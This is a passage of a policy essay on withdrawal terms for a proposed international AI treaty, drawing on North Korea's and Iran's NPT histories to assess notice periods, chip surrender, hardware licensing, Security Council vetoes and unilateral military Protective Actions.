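On the day of the announcement, ElBaradei said that he would give North Korea "a matter of weeks" to cooperate before the dispute went to the Security Council. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, told reporters, "We're going to work this deliberately." The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council in February. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Withdrawal* objects that North Korea's way of counting left the Council only one day before the exit, and that the Council did nothing then or in the next two years. The second objection is more serious, because governments that did not act in two years, for reasons of Council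 politics rather than lack of time, would probably not have acted in an extra nine months of notice.

Reprocessing did move faster. North Korea said it had reprocessed its spent fuel rods by June 2003, and after that the plutonium could have been anywhere. If North Korea had served three new months of notice with inspectors at the storage pond, they could have watched the rods until 10 April. That would have been valuable to a government that was ready to act on what the inspectors saw, but no government was ready.

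Members of an AI agreement might have the opposite problem of being willing to act but finding out too late. The Korean case offers no evidence about how well a notice period would work in that situation, because nobody there ran out of time.

### Would a long notice period drive states to leave in secret?

Finke warns that an agreement that gives its members too little freedom makes violations more likely. If leaving takes a year and means losing its chips, a government that wants to leave may prefer to stay and cheat, or to leave without telling anyone.

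Some governments would cheat secretly whatever the notice period, because a state that can cheat undetected gives up its main advantage by announcing its exit, even a month ahead. The length of the notice period matters for a government that would leave openly if the terms were easy but cheat if they were hard. An open exit is clearly better for the other members. If such a state gave four months' notice, honoured it and kept its chips, they would have about 150 days before it could finish a 30-day breakout. If it cheated instead, they would have 30 days, minus the time they took to notice.

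This is a good argument against making the notice period longer than necessary. In the example above, 60 to 90 days would be enough for the response alone. The remaining months are for removing chips, which might not take a year. A departing member's chips should already be in known places, so disabling them or shipping them out might take no longer than the 120 days new members have to gather them, though dismantling chip factories could take longer. A notice period of four to six months might then be enough. This would bring the MIRI figure close to Finke's, but it would not settle the disagreement, because Finke's departing member wants to keep its chips to race an outsider.

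A long notice period could also make the remaining members rush to give notice themselves. Suppose one member gives twelve months' notice in January. If a rival waits to see whether that member really leaves, and gives its own notice only the following January, it would have to obey the limits for another year while the first state was free of them. It is safer for the rival to give notice immediately and revoke it if the crisis passes. Every other member can reason the same way, as depositors do in a bank run, and a longer notice period makes waiting riskier.

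In 2003 the James Martin Center worried that North Korea's exit could lead other states to leave the NPT, but so far no other state has announced its withdrawal. The MIRI draft would also discourage hasty notices, because a state that gave notice would have to start surrendering its chips, but this would deter only governments that meant to comply. A rule allowing any member to leave on the same day as the first to withdraw, without separate notice, would remove the reason to hurry. However, a single departure could then end the agreement for everyone on a date known in advance.

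## Can obligations outlast membership?

A state that has left a treaty can still have obligations under it, but they matter only if someone can enforce them. After 2003, nobody managed to enforce any obligations North Korea still had under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What still bound North Korea

Under Article 26 of North Korea's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *Agreement of 30 January 1992* (1992), the inspectors' rights lasted only as long as North Korea was a party to the NPT. If its withdrawal was valid, those rights ended when it left the treaty.

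According to *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (Carlson, 2020), North Korea's 1977 arrangement with the IAEA, which covered a Soviet-supplied research reactor, should legally have come back into force in 2003 but has stayed dormant. Article 23 had suspended it only while the newer agreement lasted. The inspectors who returned in 2007 worked under a new, narrower deal that did not let them apply safeguards at that reactor.

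North Korea's 1977 duty to accept inspections formally remained in force after it left the treaty, because the duty was tied to a piece of equipment and did not depend on membership. But even if North Korea had honoured it in full, inspectors would have gained access to little more than a research reactor.

Governments that reject North Korea's withdrawal think all its old duties still apply, but no inspectors have returned to the country since 2009. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes how officials at NPT conferences kept North Korea's name plate behind the chair's desk. Displaying it would have meant that the country was still a member, and throwing it away would have meant that it had left. The IAEA's legal fact sheet, last updated in March 2026, still lists North Korea's 1992 safeguards agreement. In May 2026 North Korea's envoy to the United Nations said that the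 NPT did not bind his country under any circumstances, and called attempts to enforce it a "wanton violation" of international law (Bernama, 2026).

### Liability without a remedy

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets the default rules for leaving a treaty. Article 70 releases a departing state from further performance but preserves the rights, obligations and legal situations the treaty has already created. The state also stays responsible for breaches it committed before its exit took effect, including during the notice period. Helfer, in *Terminating Treaties*, thinks this discourages states from using exit to escape the consequences of cheating. In Resolution 1887, the Security Council affirmed this responsibility for states that leave the NPT (text in United Nations, *Historic Summit of Security Council Pledges Support for Progress on Stalled Efforts*, 2009).

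Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, explains why the principle achieves so little. A state that has broken international law must stop the breach and repair the injury. But once the safeguards agreement has ended, refusing inspectors is no longer a breach that the state must stop. It is also hard to say which states a few kilograms of undeclared plutonium had injured, or what would compensate them. Joyner endorses another lawyer's conclusion that the law of state responsibility applies in theory but has little relevance in practice.

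There was also no obvious court to go to. North Korea's safeguards agreement provided for arbitration, but excluded disputes over a finding by the IAEA's Board that the agency could not verify the country's nuclear material. Joyner also argues that North Korea may have broken only its safeguards agreement, not the NPT, while Ford holds that it broke both.

Article 70 can even help the state that leaves. Joyner reads its protection of existing rights as covering civilian nuclear equipment that a state received as a member, which would leave the state with no general duty to return or dismantle it. Joyner also rejects some lawyers' argument that safeguards duties survive withdrawal, because Article 26 is so clear. In a working paper on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a group of NPT members accepts that a state is no longer bound once it has properly completed its withdrawal,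 but argues that safeguards should still apply to what the state acquired as a member.

In Resolution 1887, the Security Council tried to close this gap through supply contracts. It encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back nuclear equipment and material, and any plutonium made with them, if the buyer left its safeguards agreement. It also urged exporters to require safeguards that would continue after exit. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) had proposed a similar right of return four years earlier. The idea is sound, because a duty under a separate contract does not end when a state leaves the treaty. However, the resolution does not oblige exporters to include these terms, and Ford calls it the only action that has followed from years of proposals. Such contracts would not have recovered North Korea's plutonium anyway, because North Korea had made it in a reactor it built itself.

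After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the UN Security Council also demanded that the country retract its withdrawal and return to the NPT. The Council repeated both demands in 2009. These were new duties under the UN Charter rather than surviving duties under the NPT. Joyner doubts that the Council has the power to make a state rejoin a treaty. North Korea ignored the demands, and Euronews reported this year that the country calls its nuclear path "irreversible".

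Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards work when North Korea left, wants the Council to settle the rules before the next withdrawal. Ford reports that Goldschmidt proposes a binding resolution that would keep a departing state's most sensitive plants under "irreversible" safeguards and bar it from using safeguarded material in weapons. Many non-aligned states object that the NPT already treats them unfairly and that the resolution would lock them into it. Ford, who wants to deter nearly all withdrawals, concedes that changing the terms after states have signed is somewhat odd.

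People drafting an AI agreement don't have this problem, since nobody has signed one. They also have a precedent in investment treaties. Helfer notes that many of these protect existing investments for 10, 15 or 20 years after the treaty ends. But an investor can still be compensated years later, whereas a ruling against a state that has already built dangerous AI would come too late.

### What the MIRI draft demands

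The MIRI draft avoids most of these weaknesses by making the departing state act before it leaves. Paragraph 3 of Article XV requires the state, during its notice period, to help the agreement's technical body and the members of the Executive Council certify that it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI after its exit.

The state must therefore give up every chip cluster above the 16-H100 limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. It can send them abroad to be held under arrangements the Council approves, or permanently disable them under supervision. The article does not provide for any payment in return.

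The certificate is impossible to issue if read literally, because it has to cover the deployment of any system above the agreement's training limits. Many such models are already public. Scher and colleagues estimate that training one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times the draft's limit, yet the model runs on a single H100. No inspector could confirm that a country had deleted every copy. A workable certificate would have to be limited to what a state could do with large clusters.

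The draft also has no rule for what happens if the notice period ends without a certificate. The state must cooperate, but its exit takes effect on schedule whether or not the inspectors are satisfied. Drafters could make the exit wait for the certificate. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of war victims are a partial precedent, because a state at war cannot leave them until peace has been concluded. But whoever issues the certificate could then stop a member from leaving indefinitely by withholding it. The United States and China could each do this under the MIRI draft, because the Council decides by consensus and must approve where the chips go. A companion version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of the book that inspired the draft, seems safer because the inspectorate alone approves the arrangements.

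Under Paragraph 4, a former member remains subject to Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence. This provision is a warning that leaving gives no protection, but it imposes no duty on the former member. The warning has force only if the remaining members are willing to act.

Scher and colleagues say that their exit measures go beyond what they readily found in the history of withdrawal clauses. They cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, despite its withdrawal, as a precedent for paragraph 4. Those sanctions are a precedent for punishing a state outside a treaty, but not for disarming a state as it leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that the sanctions did not stop North Korea's programme.

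### Controls that work without the leaver's consent

Scher and colleagues mention several ways other states could disable or seize the chips of a government that refused to hand them over. They leave these out of the draft because they wanted to limit it to minimal deterrence.

One way to make obligations outlast membership is to build chips that run only with a valid licence, which several states must renew. If a country left, the others would stop renewing its licences and its chips would stop working, without anyone having to enter the country.

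The licences would have to be short. A state with 100,000 H100s needs 29 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. If all its chips had fresh three-month licences on the day it left, it could finish three such runs before they expired. If the licences expired evenly over the three months, it could still finish one run in about 36 days. With one-month licences expiring evenly, it could complete only about half a run. But even a one-day licence would leave enough time for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which takes seven hours.

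A licensing system must also specify whose approval a chip needs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a system in which a licence from any one of several major states is enough. No single rival could then switch off a country's chips, but a major state that left the agreement could license its own. If every major state must approve, any one of them could switch off the others' chips and use that power to extract concessions in a trade dispute. If the United States and China are the only licensors, no intermediate rule is possible.

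People who fear an AI race might still tolerate a mutual veto. If one of the two countries left and each stopped licensing the other's chips, both would lose most of their AI computing power and could not use those chips to race. Hospitals and businesses that relied on the chips would lose their AI services too. Aarne and Petrie suggest a fallback in which an unlicensed chip can still do small computations and run models already approved as safe. This would remove much of the danger of blackmail and accidental shutdowns, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

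The technology for licensing is only partly ready. Commercial chips already have security features, but Aarne and Petrie expect these to fall short of what rival governments would need, since each side would have to be sure the other had not hidden a weakness in the design. They suggest that each country could supply its own security processor and the chip would work only when the two processors agree, though a simple fault in one processor might then shut down a working chip. A state that possesses the chips could try to defeat the locks, so inspections would still be necessary. Chips without locks would also remain in use for years after the first locked ones appeared.

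A mutual shut-off switch would be faster than licensing because nobody would have to wait for a licence to expire. American and Chinese officials would install switches in each other's chip clusters that could disable them permanently. Scher and colleagues describe this in a single sentence, so there is no detailed design to assess. The switch also looks more dangerous than licensing, because a licence that lapses by mistake can be renewed, while a false alarm or a stolen command could permanently destroy a country's AI infrastructure. In a crisis, each government might also want to use its switch before the other did.

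Placing data centres in third countries requires no new technology. If their owner left the agreement, the host or the other members could confiscate or destroy the chips. However, the host might keep the chips for itself or give in to threats from the owner. Governments would also want to keep the chips they use for military and intelligence work at home, and rivals would worry about those chips most.

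### Should the chips enforce the rules?

Aarne and Petrie mainly propose putting a secure processor beside each AI chip. In a verification-only agreement, the processor would prove what the chip had been used for, and members would retaliate if anyone broke the rules or stopped providing proof. In a ruleset agreement, the chip would not run forbidden work, such as training a model above a set size, and no member could change the rules alone.

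They use a simple model of two rival powers to compare the temptation to cheat. Each power values continued cooperation at 1, and values both losing the race and a catastrophe at 0. Neither gains by cheating as long as

U × (1 − p) × w < 1

where U is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that whoever cheats first goes on to win if there is no catastrophe. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 74%. If winning is worth 2 instead, the limit drops to 56%, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. Raising the risk of catastrophe to 33% would bring the limit back up to about 75%.

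Aarne and Petrie conclude that a verification-only agreement probably gives a cheating state a smaller advantage than a ruleset agreement does. When members of a verification-only agreement detect cheating, they can respond immediately with their own unrestricted chips, which keeps w close to 50%. In a ruleset agreement, a state that had secretly freed its chips would face rivals whose chips were still restricted, and they might need a long time to remove the restrictions.

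This is a good argument about secret cheating, but open withdrawal is different. A state that leaves a verification-only agreement keeps a full set of unrestricted chips. If it leaves a ruleset agreement, its existing chips still block forbidden work, and it has to make new ones while others watch. Drafters therefore have to decide whether they are more worried about secret cheating or open withdrawal.

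The model also relies on a threat to resume the race, which offers little reassurance to people who expect the race to kill everyone. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a verification-only agreement could collapse suddenly, because all the chips would be available for forbidden work at once. They also accept that it would be unstable if a state could gain a decisive advantage before others could respond. In April 2025 they thought this implausible, because the state might have only hours to do it. A site with a million H100s could now finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in three days, and nobody knows whether a run of that size would give a decisive advantage.

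For most countries, combining verification with licences looks best. Members could rely on verification in normal times and keep licences as a backstop. The licences would also disable any chips that a government claimed to have lost. This combination works less well between the two licensors, for the reasons given above.

### What can be taken back?

Exit terms can only recover things that exist in limited numbers and that somebody can find.

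| Asset | Can other states recover or disable it? | What they could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, if they know where the chips are | Stop new deliveries |
| Chip-making equipment | Yes | Withhold spare parts and servicing |
| Data centre buildings and power supply | Partly, but Article XV does not list them | Watch for new chips arriving |
| Model weights | No, because copies are cheap and easy to hide | Limit the chips available to run them |
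| Training methods | No | Keep later discoveries secret |
| Skilled people | No | Offer them work elsewhere |

(Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.)

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. They point to a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Members of an AI agreement could make a similar offer to researchers in a country that leaves, but its government could forbid them to accept.

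The right-hand column depends on duties that bind the states that stay. Article VIII of the MIRI draft forbids members to fund, teach or share banned research, or to provide chips for it, and this would also cover help for a former member. In 2008 the United States and South Korea proposed something similar for the NPT, calling on all states to end nuclear cooperation with any country that withdrew. These duties are the easiest to maintain after a withdrawal because they require nothing from the state that has left.

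### More valuable and harder to enforce

Exit obligations are more valuable when a state can break out quickly. A state that kept its chips could finish a large training run within weeks of leaving the agreement, while one that had given them up might need years.

It also makes any duty that falls due after the exit harder to enforce. In 2003 the IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the Security Council 43 days after the inspectors left, which would be long enough to finish a 29-day training run. A promise to admit inspectors after leaving, or to return chips within six months, would give almost no protection against a government that moved quickly.

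Drafters should therefore rely as little as possible on obligations that apply after a state leaves. A departing state should surrender its chips while it is still a member, and the other members should be able to disable any it keeps. Even these protections weaken as better methods reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model.

### Would a great power sign this?

The obvious objection is that no great power would agree to disarm as a condition of leaving. The terms look worst for a state that leaves because its rival has cheated. The United States left a treaty on medium-range missiles in 2019, citing Russian violations. Under terms like those in Article XV, it would have had to give up its missiles before leaving, and Russia would have helped decide where they went.

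A wronged state would probably look for an alternative to ordinary withdrawal. As Helfer notes, the law of treaties treats ending a treaty over another party's breach separately, and a government that did this could argue that paragraph 3 did not apply to it. A cheating state could make the same argument. It would be better for the agreement to say that if the inspectorate finds serious cheating, the other members no longer have to surrender their chips. The Executive Council must have no power over that finding, because the accused state might have a veto there.

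Scher and colleagues respond to the broader objection by arguing that access to chips is the reward for joining, so a state that leaves gives it up. They also assume that leaders would sign only after coming to see superintelligence as a threat to their own countries, which would make leaving to build it less attractive.

This is a reasonable answer for a country that imports its chips. It is much weaker for the United States and China, which already have large numbers of chips and would be joining mainly to restrain each other. A reward discourages a member from leaving only if the member has received it and the others can take it back. North Korea joined the NPT for Soviet power reactors that never arrived, so the other members had no such reward to reclaim when it left.

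## Who would act against a state that leaves, and who could block them?

A state leaving the NPT must notify the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force but has no duty to do either. A resolution needs nine votes in favour from the Council's fifteen members. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) can veto it by voting against it, but an abstention does not block it.

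### The Council's record on North Korea

| Date | What prompted the Council | What the Council did | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1993 | North Korea's first notice of withdrawal | Asked it to reconsider and honour its safeguards agreement (Resolution 825) | 13 in favour, China and Pakistan abstaining |
| February 2003 | The IAEA's referral after the second exit | Took no measures | None |
| July 2006 | Missile launches | Condemned them and restricted missile trade | Unanimous |
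| October 2006 | First nuclear test | Imposed the first nuclear sanctions | Unanimous |
| 2009–2017 | Five more nuclear tests, and missile launches | Tightened the sanctions repeatedly | Unanimous each time |
| May 2022 | More missile launches | Failed to tighten the sanctions | 13 in favour, China and Russia vetoing |
| March 2024 | Expiring mandate of the sanctions experts | Failed to renew it | 13 in favour, Russia vetoing, China abstaining |

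The UN Security Council reacted far more strongly to North Korea's weapons than to either withdrawal. Resolution 825, its response to the first withdrawal in 1993, carried no penalty. After the second, the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Council in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions over the nuclear program until 44 months later, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

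No permanent member vetoed Security Council action on the withdrawal in 2003, because no government put a draft to a vote. China had voted for the referral at the IAEA, but Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes that it worked to keep the Council from acting on the withdrawal and succeeded until the test. The first veto over North Korea's nuclear programme came in 2022. Until then, China and Russia had voted for every round of sanctions, including deep cuts in the country's coal exports and oil supplies.

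An expected veto can stop a proposal as effectively as a real one, since diplomats rarely spend months on a draft they expect to fail. It can also give governments an excuse not to act, and several had their own reasons for holding back in 2003. The United States was about to invade Iraq, and Powell had made the case for war to the Council a week before the IAEA's referral. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, and Ford himself notes that North Korea's threat to Seoul had deterred an American invasion for decades. The United States also preferred talks that included China, which hosted a first round that April. China might well have vetoed sanctions, but I doubt the United States would have pushed hard for them that spring even without the threat of a veto.

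Besides holding a veto, China was North Korea's main trading partner, so sanctions would have achieved little without its help, whatever the Council decided. An AI agreement could remove the veto and still depend on whoever supplies the departing state to make sanctions work.

Ford argues that Russia and China tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies. The unanimous votes up to 2017 are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this claim, though the later vetoes fit it well. A great power might shield a friendly state that left an AI agreement if it saw frontier AI mainly as a source of military advantage. Doing so would make little sense if it came to believe that superintelligence would endanger everyone, including the country that built it.

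### Acting without the Council

Besides "irreversible" safeguards, Goldschmidt wants the UN Security Council to declare in advance that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT threatens international peace. As a fallback, he would limit the declaration to states the IAEA has already found in violation. Ford sees little chance that the Council will agree. In 2022 he proposed that like-minded governments act on their own to make the consequences of leaving more severe.

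These governments would publicly commit to act against any withdrawal that endangered peace. Their national laws would impose mandatory sanctions on a state that left after breaking the treaty. Each government could decide whether a state had broken it, because the IAEA does not rule on violations of the NPT itself. The United States and its allies would also agree that an exit by a violator, or by a country hostile to one of them, threatens them all and could justify invoking NATO's mutual defence clause. Ford also wants the take-back clauses that Resolution 1887 encouraged, and stricter inspections to give governments more time to organise a response.

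Ford concedes that this would be weaker than binding Council resolutions. Governments would also be tempted to judge friends and enemies by different standards. Ford himself makes an exception for a democracy that faces invasion and can no longer rely on its allies. He wants the United States to strengthen its alliances so that none of its partners ends up in that position. But mandatory sanctions would have helped in 2003, because they would have taken effect even while governments were busy with Iraq.

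The plan suits AI chips better than it suited North Korea's nuclear program. The few governments that control the supply of advanced chips could cut off most departing states without asking the UN Security Council, though they would have much less power over China.

### Who needs the votes?

The Council's later disputes show that it matters a great deal whether a penalty needs a vote to start or a vote to stop.

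In December 2017 the Council promised to restrict North Korea's oil supplies further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in 2022, but China and Russia vetoed the new resolution the Council needed to carry out its promise.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, by contrast, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the return of sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the next month. Russia and China could not stop this, but they called the result invalid and are therefore unlikely to enforce the sanctions.

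The experts who monitored the North Korean sanctions needed the UN Security Council to renew their mandate every year, so Russia was able to end their work with a single veto in 2024. The sanctions had no expiry date and stayed in force. Eleven governments then set up their own monitoring team outside the UN.

An AI agreement could copy the snapback. If a departing state missed a deadline for surrendering its chips, deliveries of new chips could stop at once without a vote, and resume only when the inspectorate certified that the state had caught up. The rule would sometimes punish an honest delay, but members could restart deliveries within days.

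Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change to the agreement's limits lapses unless the Executive Council approves it, so either the United States or China could cancel such a change by doing nothing.

### Protective Actions

Articles X to XII of the MIRI draft deal with suspected cheating, covering intelligence and challenge inspections, disputes between members, and Protective Actions, which can include military force. Because the Executive Council needs consensus, either the United States or China can block a challenge inspection or a finding of violation, including one that concerns its own sites or a friendly state's.

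Scher and colleagues avoid this deadlock by letting any member use force alone, without the Executive Council's prior approval, if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The target can be another member, a former member or a state that never joined. Except in an emergency, the acting state should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. Its action must be necessary and proportionate, and it must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat has gone. It may not use the action as a pretext to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate if it follows these rules, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

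No state can therefore delay the response with a veto, which matters if the others have only weeks to stop a breakout. The threat is also more credible, because a state planning to race cannot count on one powerful ally to protect it.

The main cost is a higher risk of attacking a state that has done nothing wrong. Suppose that five members are able to carry out a strike. In a false alarm, each has a 2% chance of wrongly deciding to attack. In a real breakout, each has a 70% chance of recognising it and being willing to act. If they decide independently, the results depend heavily on how many must agree:

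| States that must agree | Chance of an attack in a false alarm | Chance of an attack in a real breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| Any two of the five | 0.4% | 97% |
| Both members of a two-state council | 0.04% | 49% |

*Illustrative figures*

Requiring a second state to agree prevents nearly all the mistaken attacks in this example and very few of the justified ones. But real governments would not decide independently. The United States and Britain both believed in 2003 that Iraq had banned weapons, so this rule would not have prevented that war. Requiring two states to agree still seems better than allowing one to act alone, provided enough members outside the dispute are able to strike.

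A government could also use a Protective Action to weaken a rival's economy or armed forces. Evidence about secret AI research would often come from spies, so the attacker might refuse to show it to anyone. The review after an attack offers little protection against the United States or China, because either can block a finding against itself.

The promise not to retaliate is also weak. A government whose data centres have just been blown up may think the accusation was false or the attack excessive, and it may have nuclear weapons. The draft's rules might keep third countries from joining in, but they are unlikely to stop the attacked country from retaliating.

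The legal basis for using force is doubtful too. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and it overrides other treaties. Scher and colleagues appeal to self-defence. Many lawyers would extend self-defence to an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is much further from an armed attack than that. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Members of an AI agreement could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory, but it is harder to argue that this consent survives a lawful exit, and a country that never joined would not have given it.

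### Deterrence without an agreement

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a kind of deterrence that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals will sabotage the project because they could not accept the risk that it would succeed. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and believe the leading powers are already in this position.

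Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and eventually bomb the data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest limiting a conflict by building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how each side would escalate.

Under this system, a state would gain little by leaving an agreement, because its rivals could sabotage a dangerous project whether or not the state was a member. But they would have to know that the project existed. A bid for AI dominance is harder to recognize than a nuclear attack, because it may look like a large commercial training run or consist mainly of better methods that run on ordinary chips. David Abecassis, a co-author of the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need a clearer limit, set well before anyone was close to superintelligence.

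A second criticism is that sabotage may only delay an AI project. The developer can repair its data centre, restore a saved copy of the model, and spread its chips over more sites. Rivals who expect these defences to improve have a reason to attack early, before they know how dangerous the project is. Mutual assured destruction discouraged first strikes because neither side could escape retaliation, but a state might hope that sabotaging a data centre would bring only a mild response.

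Defenders can reply that deterrence does not have to be perfect and that large training runs are easy to disrupt. This is a fair answer for huge, visible projects, which inspectors would also be likely to find, but a much weaker one for hidden projects.

### Iran as a test

Israel and the United States have used force against Iran's nuclear programme without the Security Council's authorisation, which provides some evidence about what happens when states act alone.

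The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, and Israel attacked the country's nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). The finding concerned Iran's failure to cooperate with a long investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The United States joined the attack during the twelve-day war that followed. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) calls these strikes illegal.

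The bombing badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants and left other governments knowing much less about the programme. Later that month Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, complaining that the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors had returned by November 2025, but they were working at facilities that the attacks had not damaged (Grossi's statement to the Board, IAEA 2025).

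The uranium that inspectors can no longer check includes 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That enrichment level is a short technical step from weapons-grade, and the amount could be enough for up to ten bombs.

An attack on data centres could have a similar result. If it destroyed 90% of a state's 100,000 H100s and the state moved the rest to an unknown place, the remaining 10,000 could complete the MIRI draft's largest permitted training run in three days. A run a hundred times larger would take 289 days. The attackers would gain time, but they would need inspectors to find the remaining chips, and the attack would give the state a reason to keep inspectors out.

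The first attack did not end the dispute. On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Iran responded with missiles and drones and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that a memorandum on ending the war, signed on 18 June, gave the United States and Iran 60 days to negotiate a final agreement. The deadline passed without an agreement. In early September the United States destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

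Meanwhile, in June 2026, the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran let inspectors back into the bombed sites and account for the missing uranium, but it did not involve the Security Council, according to Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026). On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. China, Russia and Niger voted against.

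The Council met on 27 October, and Grossi urged Iran to grant access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that many saw the referral as largely symbolic, since China and Russia can veto sanctions. As in 2003, governments expected a veto, though none had yet been cast.

Iran argues that the attacks caused the non-compliance. Its ambassador to the IAEA told the Board that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites "materially impossible". This is a reasonable explanation for some of the delay, but not for the Board's June 2025 finding, which came before the bombing. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, has also said the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests access depends on politics as well as safety.

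### Would Iran leave?

Iran threatened to leave the NPT years before the strikes, and Ford cites examples from 2018 and 2020. The strikes have made the threat more concrete. In September 2026, lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill to the body that manages parliament's business, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November, members of the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, were also calling for a review of Iran's membership in the treaty. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) attributes these calls to a loss of confidence in safeguards after the strikes.

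Iran's government has not ruled out leaving the treaty. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that Iran had not decided and that its choice would depend on American behaviour. In Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), published on 1 November, he suggested that Iran could leave if the attacks resumed. On 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, said that several exit bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the authorities (RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026)).

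In early December, Iran was still a member. Qatar had drafted an interim agreement under which the United States would end its naval blockade and release some frozen assets, and Iran would admit IAEA inspectors to the bombed sites. Talks on the nuclear programme would follow. According to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), Iran was considering the plan and the White House had not responded.

### Does force deter exit?

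Iran has not left the NPT in the nearly eighteen months since the first strikes, perhaps partly because it fears that announcing an exit could bring another attack. But it has other reasons to stay. Russia and China do not support its withdrawal, according to *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* (Melnikova, 2026), and Iran can bargain with the threat to leave only while it remains a member. Leaving would also give it little more freedom to act, since it already keeps inspectors out of the sites that matter most.

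Rezaei's statements reverse the usual logic of deterrence, since Iran is threatening to leave the treaty to deter another attack. If he means what he says, more bombing would make withdrawal more likely.

Israel's earlier attacks on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 give some further evidence. Both countries were members of the NPT. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the 1981 attack led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Syria apparently did not rebuild its reactor, but it refused inspectors most of the access they wanted afterwards. In these three cases, the attacked state became more secretive and stayed in the treaty.

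Under an AI agreement, a government that fears an attack may remain a member and hide more chips and research instead of leaving. This could be worse than an open exit, which at least warns the other members.

North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed its nuclear sites, whereas Israel and the United States twice attacked Iran, which had stayed in the treaty and had no nuclear weapons. The two countries differ in other ways, including North Korea's ability to shell Seoul, but a government worried about its survival could easily conclude that it should finish its weapon before anyone can stop it. Under an AI agreement, a government that reasoned this way would keep its preparations secret until the final training run was nearly complete.

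The threat of force is more likely to discourage states from leaving if those that obey the rules are safe from attack. Members of an AI agreement could expressly promise not to attack a state that admits inspectors and surrenders its chips on schedule, even after it has given notice of withdrawal. Governments would have to believe the promise, and recent events will make that harder. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold another round of nuclear talks.

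## What if the state that leaves is a leading AI power?

North Korea's exit from the NPT barely changed the balance of nuclear power. The country's first nuclear test came 61 years after the first American one and had a yield of less than a kiloton. At the time, the United States and Russia each had thousands of warheads. No other state had to respond by leaving the treaty, and by early December 2026 none had done so.

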